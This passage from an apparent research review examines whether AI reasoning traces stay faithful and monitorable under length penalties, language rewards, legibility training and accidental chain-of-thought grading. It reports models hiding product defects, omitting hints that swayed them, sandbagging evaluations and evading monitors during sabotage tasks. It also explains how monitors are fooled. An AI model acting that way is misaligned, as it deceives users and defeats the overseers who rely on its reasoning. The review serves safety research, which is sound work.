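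They applied the repair to a customer-support model that other researchers had trained to hide product defects without revealing this in its reasoning. Before the repair, the model denied known defects 75.7% of the time, and a monitor that read its reasoning was 72.8% accurate. Afterwards, the model never denied a defect, and the monitor was 100% accurate. The monitor's perfect score is not very informative, because there was no longer any deception to detect. The change in behaviour is more impressive, because the training did not explicitly reward honesty.

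The reward uses the trained model's own probabilities, so a chain of thought in a private code could earn it too. The swapped colours example has the same problem, but here the model both writes and reads the code. The model's pretrained tendency to use words in their normal sense may prevent this. If so, the method relies on the language prior that it appears to replace.

### Penalising length

Developers also train models to reason in fewer tokens, because long chains of thought are expensive. This makes the text less like the model's usual prose without rewarding the model for saying anything different.

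Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with a length penalty and then tried to repair the result. The table gives readability and coverage scores on difficult science questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, using Emmons and colleagues' definitions.

| Model | Median tokens | Accuracy | Readability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 886 | 45% | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| After the length penalty | 256 | 46% | 0.96 | 0.74 |
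| Repaired, stronger penalty on changing outputs | 341 | 47% | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Repaired, weaker penalty on changing outputs | 598 | 46% | 0.98 | 0.86 |

The shorter reasoning was as readable as before and led to equally accurate answers, but it left out steps. The repair recovered most of them but made the text longer.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of length pressure on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The first cuts the model off at a fixed number of tokens. The second gives it a target length in the prompt and penalises it for missing the target. The third rewards a correct attempt for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

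They measured faithfulness by simulatability, which is how well other models can predict the original model's answer to a similar question. The gain is how much seeing the original model's reasoning improves the accuracy of those predictions, as a share of the largest possible improvement.

The gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. Training Olmo3-7B with a target length shortened its reasoning by about 70% and lowered the gain from 38.4% to around 21%. But rewarding Qwen3-8B for relative shortness shortened its reasoning by 65% and raised the gain from 29.8% to 33.1%.

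Most of the losses came from the models' answers becoming less consistent. In a test on diabetes records, the original Olmo3-7B based its answers almost entirely on glucose levels, and its explanations named glucose as the reason. After training with a target length, its explanations still named glucose, but its answers no longer followed glucose levels reliably, and the gain fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. A test that checks only whether the explanation names the right factor would miss this change.

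Lewis-Lim and colleagues also checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that something in the prompt had changed the answer. Monitoring worked nearly as well after training when the influence was the user's views, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. But when the influence was a misleading cue in a medical question, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured one diagnosis, training with the smallest length target lowered the monitor's score by more than 0.2 on all three models. On Qwen3-4B, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

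The shortened reasoning hid the cue in two ways. Qwen3-8B often left it out, and the share of responses in which the monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue rose from 6% to 40%. Qwen3-4B more often kept the cue but presented it as agreeing with a medical argument, and the share of responses that did this rose from 11% to 37%. In both cases, the text moved closer to the justification a doctor would normally write. A length penalty can therefore, like anchoring, replace the real reason with an ordinary-sounding one.

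Absolute length predicted these losses poorly, and the size of the reduction from a model's original length predicted them better. With the smallest target, Olmo3-7B wrote more than Qwen3-8B did under a fixed cutoff, but its monitoring score was 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) likewise separates faithfulness from efficiency. A short chain of thought can be unfaithful because it depends on information it doesn't present as support, and a long detour can be faithful if the model really follows it.

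Two other researchers compared reasoning of the same length before and after training Qwen3-4B with a length penalty. They looked at multiple-choice questions where a hint had changed the model's answer, and counted reasoning as faithful only if it used the hint as a reason for the new answer. Faithfulness rose as the model's reasoning became shorter, but responses of the same length were also more faithful after training. At the strongest penalty, the change in length explained about 41% of the increase, and the researchers couldn't explain the rest.

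Their result depends heavily on which responses count as faithful. An earlier team had searched for keywords from the hint and concluded that length penalties reduced faithfulness. When the two researchers applied their stricter test to that team's models, faithfulness increased with the penalty, because the stricter test doesn't count reasoning that mentions a hint only to dismiss it.

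## Whether readable reasoning lowers the accuracy of answers

Training a model to write readable reasoning can make it worse at its task. This happened when Sivakumaran and colleagues rewarded a model only for reasoning that other models could follow. A model can get worse at its task without its reasoning becoming less faithful, and the reverse can also happen, but the two losses are easy to confuse because the same training can affect both task performance and faithfulness.

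Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems when it mixes English and Chinese in its reasoning, and 75 when it has to use English. If it reports its real steps both times, the restriction has made it less accurate but no less faithful. In UK AISI's programming runs, by contrast, the KL penalty made the reasoning less faithful, but the code still passed its tests.

A loss of accuracy can even be slightly reassuring to an overseer, because if a model's answers change when it can't use certain words, they probably depended to some extent on the written reasoning.

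### A reward for using one language

The language reward in *DeepSeek-R1* is the proportion of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. If the target is English and 20 of 200 words are Chinese, the score is 0.9. DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward.

The language score can have more influence than its size suggests because DeepSeek's training method, GRPO, rescales the differences in reward between attempts at the same question. If all 16 attempts are correct and properly formatted, only their language scores can differ, and GRPO scales up even small differences.

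To measure this reward's effect on accuracy, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages as training went on. The reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered programming scores. DeepSeek accepted the lower scores because people prefer reasoning they can read. The comparison doesn't test faithfulness, because the reward is the same whether an English sentence is true or false.

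### Blocking a language while the model writes

Other researchers block words from one language as the model writes, without changing its training. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) did this with QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*. Given mathematics problems in Chinese, the model switched languages in 77.4% of its responses, although only about 4% of the tokens were English. Restricting it to Chinese lowered its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points.

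Some of the language switches were plausibly useful. For example, the English word "undefined" is a single token with a clear mathematical meaning. The Chinese equivalents take two tokens each, and one of them can also mean "meaningless".

But on fill-in-the-blank questions from China's college entrance exam, the same restriction raised accuracy. Li and colleagues think the model was better at these questions in Chinese and switched to English anyway. They trained a small classifier to predict from the model's activations whether a switch would help, and used it to block or force switches. Accuracy rose by 1.62 points on the first set of problems and 2.92 on the second, though the gains varied a lot between repeated tests.

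They also warn that blocking words may itself hurt performance. A reward during training gives the model a chance to adapt, which may be one reason DeepSeek found a smaller drop in performance.

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, restricted the script instead of the language. Their logic puzzles involve knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table shows accuracy averaged over three models trained on R1's outputs.

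| Language of the puzzle | No restriction | Its own script | Latin script | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% |
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% |
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% |

Restricting the models' reasoning to the puzzle's own script barely lowered accuracy for English, French or Chinese puzzles. For Hindi puzzles, it nearly eliminated correct answers, while restricting the reasoning to Latin script raised accuracy well above the unrestricted level. Latin script covers many languages, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of English, but Wang and colleagues found that the models' internal representations also favoured Latin-script words.

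Models sometimes reason in a different language from the one they were told to use. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, told models to reason and answer in the language of each mathematics problem. On the easiest Swahili problems, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1 reasoned in Swahili 89.9% of the time and got 4.5% of the answers right. On the next level of difficulty, it reasoned in Swahili 1.9% of the time and got 35.7% right. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the problems changed along with the language, but harder problems alone should have lowered the score.

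How much readable reasoning lowers accuracy depends on who has to read it. Someone who reads the language the model usually reasons in can follow its more accurate reasoning, but someone who reads only Swahili can't.

### Prover-verifier games

A text can be in good English and still be hard to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues studied this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems.

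In an initial experiment, a model rewarded only for correct answers became more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. This happened despite a small KL penalty for diverging from the starting model, so a weak penalty doesn't guarantee readable text.

Their alternative is a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier, which judges them. Each round works like this:

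1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning in two roles, which the prompt assigns. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

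The verifier learns from the sneaky solutions which mistakes it has been missing. As the verifier improves, the helpful prover has to write solutions whose correctness is easier to see.

The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions, giving them 45 seconds for each. When the model was rewarded only for correct answers, the contractors became slower and less accurate as training went on. When the model was trained with the game, they became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, they could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

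The model trained to write legible solutions still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax. A later paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), reports accuracies of about 60% for the legible model and 80% for the other. Current models solve such problems easily, so the gap is a poor guide to how much accuracy models would lose from legibility training today.

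The size of the verifier also mattered. The game worked with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable with a far smaller verifier, while a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard for people to read. Poorly chosen training settings might explain both failures, but a very capable verifier would plausibly put less pressure on the prover to write clearly.

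The contractors had to decide whether a solution was correct. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish this from explaining how the model reached its answer. A solution can be easy to check even if the model found the answer by a different method from the one the solution shows.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated how much accuracy is lost by making reasoning readable, because their model had to find the answer and present it clearly in the same text. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn its reasoning into a readable proof.

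Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models. They trained a solver to give correct answers and then kept it fixed. Next, they trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier could check them, and penalized it for changing the final answer. The combined system got 56.9% of test problems right, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a version of the original game.

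That comparison may make the new method look better than it is. Kim and Lee note that the prover in the original game had no separate space to reason before writing its proof, which could explain much of its low score. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer, as 99.8% of translations did. This standard is much weaker than faithfulness to the solver's process. If the solver reached 42 by a lucky guess, the translator could earn its reward by writing a neat derivation of 42. The design nearly eliminates the loss of accuracy, but it brings back the main weakness of early rationale generators.

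Separating the two goals doesn't always require a second model, as Sivakumaran and colleagues showed with the separate training stages of REMUL.

### Reasoning that trains models well but reads badly

Developers also use one model's reasoning as training examples for another. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested whether the examples people find clearest are also the best for training. They call such reasoning texts traces. The questions were about overlapping periods in people's lives, such as who else employed a person during a particular job. The researchers fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on correct answers paired with different traces:

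- R1 traces are DeepSeek-R1's own long chains of thought.
- Summaries condense the R1 traces to fewer than 100 words.
- Explanations are accounts of the R1 reasoning that another model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote afterwards.
- Rule-based traces name the type of overlap and quote the relevant fact.

R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, but not for Qwen3-8B. Rule-based traces gave lower accuracy than summaries or explanations.

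The researchers also asked 100 people to rate the traces on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person saw five examples of one type. (The paper calls these figures medians, but values such as 3.46 look more like averages.)

| Rating | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Rule-based traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| It agrees with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
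| It has no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The traces that were best for training therefore got the worst ratings. Their extra working, rather than being hard to read, could explain the gain, because R1 traces go through the dates one by one while a rule-based trace goes straight to the right fact. A fairer test would include traces as thorough as R1's but better organised.

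In other tests, Bhambri and colleagues compared rule-based traces with deliberately wrong traces in the same format. The wrong traces were still paired with correct answers. The table shows accuracy on the same kind of question.

| Model | Answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |

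The two smaller models answered less accurately after training on correct traces than after training on answers alone, and training on wrong traces gave slightly better accuracy than either. The larger model showed a different pattern, and results on two other sets of questions were mixed. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the models learned the format of the traces and ignored their meaning. In the two smaller models trained on wrong traces, they found no statistically significant link between whether a trace was correct and whether the answer was correct.

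### Why high ratings don't show faithfulness

Bhambri and colleagues group two of the ratings under "faithfulness": whether the trace agrees with the facts given and whether it has major gaps. Participants could compare a trace with those facts, but they could not know how the model had reached its answer. Their ratings therefore measure perceived faithfulness, which is closer to plausibility.

Readers can misjudge how much an explanation leaves out. Participants saw fewer gaps in the summaries than in the R1 traces, even though a summary of fewer than 100 words has to leave out steps from a long trace.

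One of the examples concerns a nineteenth-century Canadian politician. The R1 trace ends with the conclusion that he held two other offices while he was a member of the House of Commons. The corresponding explanation rules out one of them on the grounds that nobody could sit in the House of Commons and the Senate at once. That argument doesn't appear in the R1 trace. Someone who read only the explanation would find the argument sensible and have no reason to suspect that the original reasoning was different.

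### The incentive to keep reasoning readable

These experiments give a developer who cares mainly about accuracy little reason to abandon English. Restricting the models to Latin script barely lowered accuracy on English puzzles and raised it on Hindi, Arabic and Japanese ones. The developer does have grounds for letting a model reason in English for a Hindi-speaking user and translate only the answer. An English-speaking overseer could follow that reasoning, though the user couldn't.

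Developers have less incentive to keep reasoning readable when training on correct answers makes it hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues needed extra training to prevent this, and the resulting model was less accurate. A developer competing on test scores may not accept the lower accuracy unless its customers value readable reasoning.

Customers have less reason to care whether the reasoning is readable if they never see it. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati point out in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models write a summary for users alongside the chain of thought. They recommend using chains of thought only to improve performance and producing explanations for users separately. If developers follow this advice, oversight becomes the main reason to keep the chain of thought readable, and developers bear the loss of accuracy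 even though much of the benefit goes to other people.

Another argument for separating the two texts is safety. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training pressure on the chain of thought could make a model more likely to hide its intentions. Leaving the chain of thought alone avoids that pressure, but helps an overseer only if the reasoning stays readable anyway.

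## What is observed in released reasoning models

Released models have long training pipelines that usually combine several kinds of anchoring. Most of their reasoning is easy to read, but it sometimes leaves out or misstates what led to the answer. Some models have produced reasoning that people struggle to follow.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

Researchers often test released models by adding something irrelevant to a question and checking whether the reasoning acknowledges its influence. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, for example by telling models that a supposed expert favoured one answer. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their chains of thought didn't mention it.

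In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the test to models trained to reason at length, adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. UK AISI's models behaved similarly when loopholes were easy to exploit.

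Young ran a similar test on 12 open models, the newest from early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning openly relied on the hint.

It did so in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size was a poor guide to it. The kind of hint also mattered:

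| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| Someone obtained the answer key without authorisation | 79.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Hidden data attached to the question gives the answer | 69.9% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |

Models were more likely to say so when they broke rules than when they deferred to an expert or to themselves. The language prior alone doesn't explain this difference, because worked answers to exam questions seldom cite either a professor's choice or a stolen answer key.

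These rates depend heavily on the judge. Young also used a looser method, which accepted any chain of thought containing certain keywords and had three other models judge the rest. For the professor hint, this method gave a rate of 97.3%, compared with 53.9% when Claude was the judge. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude often judged that the reasoning didn't rely on the professor's opinion. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Claude as the judge, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the higher score to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model.

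Readers who see only the final answer learn much less than those who also see the chain of thought. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young describes this gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the models only to choose an option, and a short answer may leave out other reasons as well as the hint.

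### Coherent arguments for contradictory answers

Researchers can also detect unfaithful explanations without giving the model a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" They removed pairs where the same answer to both could be reasonable, which left 4,834 pairs.

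In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was first asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no again, and its explanation was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. In other pairs, models gave the same film different release dates depending on the question.

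Each model answered every question ten times. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that type of question leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 percentage points.
- The question it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

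By this standard, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini and 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Models trained to reason at length had much lower rates, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly when it had a much larger thinking budget. On some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information, it now made up reasons for a yes or a no.

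An innocent explanation is that a question's wording affects which facts the model recalls. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the leanings are systematic and partly detectable in the model's activations before it starts reasoning. But they describe their measure as a test of behaviour, which can't establish what happened inside the model.

The paper's comparison of two Llama models is relevant to anchoring. Llama 3.1 70B, a pretrained model that is close to a pure language prior, had 3.25% unfaithful pairs, compared with 2.09% for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a later version trained to follow instructions. So pretraining alone can produce plausible arguments for an answer the model already leans towards, and later training doesn't necessarily make this worse. The two versions differ in other ways, so the small improvement may have nothing to do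 with moving away from the prior.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes models whose reasoning looks responsible while their output misrepresents a document. The models had to stay faithful to sources they might object to. In 65.1% of its chains of thought, the Claude model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. When GPT-4o failed, it usually discussed the document's structure and departed from the content without saying so. DeepSeek-V3 was faithful 81.3% of the time.

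The paper treats Claude's pattern as the more dangerous one, because a monitor that doesn't know the original instruction sees only sensible concern about misinformation. But Claude's reasoning may have accurately explained why it departed from the source. If so, the reasoning was faithful to the model's process even though the output was not faithful to the document. GPT-4o's silence is closer to the failure that anchoring explanations to ordinary language might cause.

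### Whether these tests overstate the problem

Some researchers think people read too much into hint tests. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to treating every unmentioned hint as unfaithfulness. A model's computation may not fit into a step-by-step story, so any account in words has to leave something out. People's explanations of their own decisions also omit many influences.

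Tests that alter a model's reasoning can understate its faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into Claude models' chains of thought and checked whether the answers changed. If an inserted sentence says that people in Paris mostly speak Italian, a model may ignore it because it learned in training that they mostly speak French. The test counts this against the model's faithfulness, even though the model never wrote the false sentence and has good reason to reject it.

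METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that overseers should ask whether a model's reasoning contains enough information to monitor the model in practice. METR suggests treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad for hard tasks. PulseAugur's summary, *AI chain-of-thought reasoning is informative for safety analysis despite unfaithfulness*, reports that models were almost always faithful when a task was complex enough to need written reasoning. A detector could also often tell that a model had used a clue even when the model's reasoning was unfaithful.

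This is a good answer to the claim that chains of thought are useless. It is less convincing for the cases Arcuschin and colleagues describe, where models changed dates and standards of argument to fit an answer. It also gives little reassurance about misconduct that a model can carry out without writing anything down.

People also often trust chains of thought too much. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret a model. The share was 38% among the 42 medical papers and 63% among the 27 papers on autonomous systems, though both samples are small. Omitting the real cause of a diagnosis from an explanation is a serious fault if doctors treat the explanation as complete.

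### Reasoning that people can't read

Jose (2025) examined 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and stray foreign characters in their reasoning, then returned to coherent prose in the final answer. The Claude models' reasoning was easier to read. Reasoning became less readable as questions got harder and, within the same training approach, as models got larger.

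Jose tested whether the unreadable parts were useful by cutting the reasoning off where it became illegible and making the models answer from what came before. Accuracy fell by 53%. That suggests the models were using the later text, but the cut also removed any readable reasoning that followed, and losing reasoning of any kind would probably lower accuracy.

Another researcher later ran Jose's code on R1 through a different hosting company. Both runs used 100 graduate-level science questions without the usual answer choices, with three attempts at each. GPT-4o scored the reasoning, giving higher scores to text that was harder to read.

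| DeepSeek-R1 | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Chains scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Chains scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

On the questions where the reasoning from the original host was least readable, 78% of that host's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the new host's. The gibberish therefore probably came from a fault in how the original host ran the model.

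Jose found this convincing and accepted that the paper no longer had good evidence for some of its claims. The paper should have checked each host's accuracy first, and its judge had sometimes marked reasoning as illegible when it was only hard to follow. Jose still thinks illegible text can help a model, even if readable text would help it more. The person who did the re-run agreed that the new results don't rule this out. In a further test with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, Jose had found almost no overall link between readability and correct answers.

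Because the correction puts R1's score in doubt, comparing R1 with R1-Zero in Jose's data also can't provide evidence about anchoring. R1-Zero's average score was 4.59, only slightly worse than R1's 4.30. If both scores were reliable, they would suggest that R1's warm start and language reward hardly improved its readability.

Reasoning can also be hard to use even when it contains no gibberish. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models gradually longer portions of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded how often they reached the right answer. Across 12 open models, the reasoning of more accurate models tended to help the small models less. The correlation was −0.39, and it hardly changed when the researchers controlled for length. Kimi K2 Thinking was an exception, with the third-highest accuracy and the most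 helpful reasoning.

Three of these models also appear in Young's hint tests:

| Model | Rank for helping small models, out of 12 | Acknowledged hints |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3rd | 74.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 4th | 56.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11th | 84.9% |

Of the three models, GPT-OSS-120B was the most open about hints, but its reasoning was the least useful to a weaker model. QwQ's reasoning was more useful but less open about hints. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these results show that an overseer can't infer faithfulness from how easily another model can follow the reasoning.

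### Whether reasoning drifts from ordinary language by default

Jose's paper was part of a continuing dispute over whether rewarding only correct answers makes models' reasoning drift away from ordinary language unless developers prevent it.

The main evidence for drift comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Its reasoning used words such as "overshadow" and "disclaim" in odd ways, and far more often than they appear in ordinary web text. A researcher who had studied this reasoning argued that some of these words had acquired new meanings during training on difficult tasks, before any safety training. The words were common in answers to science questions as well as in tests of the model's behaviour. The final version of o3 also repeated such words in long loops, mostly because of later safety training, which included fine-tuning on chains of thought.

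On this view, readable reasoning in other companies' models is a reason to suspect that something in training made it readable, as the warm start is known to have done for R1. The claim is only that words drift in meaning, not that models invent a new language.

The researcher who re-ran the R1 experiment and another participant in the discussion disagreed. They consider o3 an outlier because the reasoning of Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models is much closer to ordinary English. Some of those models are more capable than o3, and some probably had more reinforcement learning. Even R1-Zero's reasoning was easier to read, though it had no warm start. Later OpenAI models with reasoning similar to o3's add little evidence, since OpenAI may have trained them partly on text from earlier ones. The two argue that training a model to get answers right leaves the wording of its reasoning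 largely undetermined, so the wording depends on the starting model and the details of training.

They also asked what evidence could count against the drift theory. If unreadable reasoning supports the theory, and readable reasoning shows only that the developer secretly intervened, then no observation of a released model can refute it. They knew of only one intervention on o3, and it had made the model's reasoning less readable. Their opponent replied that they were confusing fine-tuning, which caused the loops, with rewards that act directly on the reasoning.

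In Sullivan and Koller's small experiments, some model families drifted and Qwen hardly did, so the results partly support both sides. The o3 results are strong evidence that drift can happen, but one family of models is not enough to show that it happens by default.

Neither answer would settle whether keeping explanations close to ordinary language makes them less faithful. The researcher who argued that drift occurs thought developers could probably prevent it with little effort, but didn't know whether doing so would make models hide more of their reasoning.

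### Chains of thought that developers graded by accident

Outsiders can't resolve the dispute by looking up how each model was trained, because developers disclose little and don't always know themselves. OpenAI discovered that some of the models it used as graders in reinforcement learning had access to the chains of thought of the models they graded. The safety group Redwood Research examined OpenAI's account in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts.

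Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anyone who cited these models' readable reasoning as evidence of what happens without training pressure on the chain of thought would have been wrong about how Anthropic trained them.

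OpenAI concluded that its error probably did little damage. Letting the graders see the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on their scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on monitorability, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agreed but described a way for serious harm to escape these checks. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers its score only in those attempts. That would be about 15 attempts in every million. (The figure in Redwood's review is ten times too high.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish while its reasoning on every other subject stayed the same, so the monitorability score wouldn't change. Redwood put the chance that the accident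 had suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%. The scale of the training matters because a tiny fraction of an enormous run can still be a lot of training, but OpenAI treats that scale as a commercial secret.

Other influences on these models' reasoning may matter more than the accident. OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on text from older ones, which could pass on habits that no one notices. Training on outputs can also change the reasoning that precedes them. A commenter on Redwood's review raised a concern closer to anchoring: fine-tuning on chains of thought may teach a model that its reasoning should "look nice", even if it would otherwise have learned to reason openly about misconduct. The commenter was unsure how much this matters, and noted that without such fine-tuning the model's reasoning might imitate its ordinary polished answers, which could be just as unfaithful.

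### Monitorability from 2025 to late 2026

OpenAI has tried to measure directly whether reasoning text helps an overseer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses 13 evaluations, which fall into three groups:

- In an intervention test, the experimenters change something in the prompt and ask whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the behaviour changed.
- In a process test, they choose a problem with only a few possible solution methods and ask the monitor which one the model used.
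- In an outcome test, they ask the monitor to predict a property of the output that they can check, such as whether the code cheats.

Process tests come closest to measuring faithfulness to how the model worked, because the correct answer limits which steps the model could have taken.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Monitorability was very low, however, in a test of whether models reveal that they are trying to please the user. Young found a similar weakness with the professor hint.

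OpenAI also followed two large reinforcement learning runs and found that monitorability rose early on and then changed little. In another experiment, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one's performance while being easier to monitor, though it used more computing power. Asking follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" also improved monitorability. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the model wrote before answering them, because its answers revealed less.

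OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported in March 2026 that models were bad at deliberately changing how they reason, which should make it hard for them to hide misconduct from a monitor. By September, this control had improved. The news site Forkast gives controllability scores of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

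OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. The system card describes the decline in monitorability as "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations undetected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking text.

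A model that misbehaves less will also have less misconduct to disclose, and OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of 54,000 coding tasks. Less misbehaviour can't explain the results of the evasion tests, because the misconduct was part of the instructions. A few days after release, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings.

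The decline seems to have less to do with unusual wording than with how much a model can do without writing. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that base models which predict text better can also solve more without a chain of thought. Some changes in architecture have the same effect, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can make it easier for a model to control its reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues expect future models to be harder to monitor. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link with text prediction and asks all leading developers to publish their figures. The post also cites reports that Astra passes information through the same layers repeatedly before writing each token, which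 would let it do more work without writing it down.

As models improve, they will be able to get reward on more tasks without reasoning in words, and the theory predicts that anchoring does the most harm on those tasks. A KL penalty or a polished warm start that did no harm to an older model could therefore make a newer model's explanation of the same task false.

### Why comparisons between models can't isolate anchoring

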